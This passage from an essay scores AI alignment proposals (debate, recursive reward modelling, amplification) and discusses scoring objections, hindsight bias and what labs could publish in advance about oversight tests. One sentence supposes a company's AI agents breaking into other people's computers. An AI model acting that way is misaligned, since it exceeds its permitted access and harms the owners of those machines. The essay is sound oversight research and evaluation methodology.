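| Success where people fail (counts three times) | 1–13 | 6–12 | 3–7 |

Debate ranks first on the lower figures when the questions count equally. Recursive reward modelling overtakes it if product use matters most, because it is the only one of the three proposals that even partly resembles a documented product. Debate's lead grows if what matters most is success on tasks that people can't check unaided. A product manager and a researcher worried about superintelligence could therefore agree on every score and still rank the proposals differently.

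Debate's lead also depends on the mark for CriticGPT. With the more generous mark, recursive reward modelling would tie with debate in the first row, at 4 points, and in the last row, at 6.

The ranges overlap in every row, so no ranking here is secure. Amplification has the lowest score on public evidence in all three rows, but in the last row it also has the highest possible score, because nobody has published a good test of it on the hard case. The lack of a good test is a reason to run one, but it isn't evidence that amplification works.

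### Objections to scoring

Questions about what research caused and how much effort it took are hard, though perhaps not hopeless. Ngo and Marks couldn't agree on what would have happened without safety researchers' work on RLHF. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 attempt to score the whole field, used AI models to estimate how much work people have put into AI safety, and the combined range was about 3,600 to 27,000 person-years. In one case, two models given similar instructions produced estimates that didn't overlap.

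Even so, the estimate was useful. The same post puts the effort behind steam engine safety at 15,000–30,000 person-years and the Apollo moon landings at over 3 million. At either end of the range, a field that has used thousands of person-years without finishing can't be working on a trivial problem. A wide estimate can rule out extreme answers, and "unknown" is an honest score for the rest. For a single method, a controlled experiment can sometimes replace the guesswork.

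Agendas also change for good reasons, and researchers shouldn't be punished for learning. Lakatos allowed changes to the protective belt. The test is whether the new version predicts anything that the old one didn't. One reply to Leike describes amplification as "a very general framework" with two parts: a procedure that makes an agent more capable and another that trains an efficient agent to match it. That definition covers AlphaGo Zero and much of the training of reasoning models. It gives the agenda many more successes, but the agenda no longer predicts much, because almost any way of making a model more capable would fit.

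A fair scorer can accept the broad definition and give it a separate row in the table, so that its successes aren't credited to the narrow version, which had a specific argument for safety.

Companies also keep much of the evidence secret, which is why the table has so many unknowns. This secrecy is a reason to give outcomes more weight. Baron and Hershey accept that results are reasonable evidence about a decision when judges can't see what the decision-maker knew, particularly if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead them. If a company won't describe its oversight and its agents then break into other people's computers, outsiders can reasonably think worse of the oversight, and the company can respond by publishing the details.

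The people best qualified to score an agenda usually have something to gain from the result. They may have invented the agenda, may work for a company that uses it, or may have spent years criticising it. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo says he made a related mistake when he accepted an offer from an organisation called Resolution without thinking enough about how joining might be bad. He believes people in his community are reluctant to examine how incentives and power affect their thinking.

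A supporter and a critic could fill in the table separately and publish both versions, since excluding everyone with a stake would leave few people who understand the work. Any mark they agree on is probably reliable, and readers can see which evidence is behind any disagreement. To guard against hindsight bias, the organisers of an experiment could copy Fischhoff's design by showing the plan to researchers who don't know the result, asking what they expect, and publishing those expectations with the findings. If most of them expected debate to beat RLAIF, debate's success would deserve less credit than if almost nobody did.

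### What agendas and companies could publish in advance

Many of the unknowns in the table exist because nobody wrote down the right thing at the right time. When researchers propose a method or start a large project on it, they could publish a page that covers:

- the mechanism, in enough detail to show what would not count as an example
- the kind of task on which the method should help, and why people fail at it alone
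- how capable a model needs to be before the method should work
- the simpler method that it has to beat, and by how much
- a date, and a result that the researchers would accept as failure

For recursive reward modelling, the page might describe code changes of 30,000 lines with flaws planted across distant files. The researchers might predict that, by the end of 2028, reviewers with a first assistant will catch 50% of the flaws, compared with 30% for reviewers with the same time and ordinary search tools, and that a second assistant, trained with help from the first, will raise the figure to 60%. If the second assistant doesn't improve on the first, the recursive part has failed the test, even if the first is popular with developers.

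The figures in such a forecast will often be wrong, and that is fine. In April 2020, one participant in the Superalignment discussion recorded a forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus, with December 2026 as the median date for the first publicly known "weakly general" AI. Anyone can now compare that date with what happened, without relying on the forecaster's memory or goodwill.

Companies could do something similar for each major model by stating what earned a reward in training, who or what judged it, and whether people checked a sample of the verdicts. If they used a named agenda, they could say which parts they left out. None of this requires them to publish code or training data.

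Companies could list their oversight tests before running them and then report every result. Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of looking good on any one test. Over ten independent tests, its chance of looking good at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A company that publishes only its best result could easily mislead people without saying anything false, and readers can correct for this only if they know about the other nine tests.

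Some details would help competitors or people trying to get round a model's safeguards. In those cases, a company could give an outside auditor a dated, sealed statement of its prediction and agree on when to open it. The public would have to wait, but the company couldn't change the prediction in the meantime.
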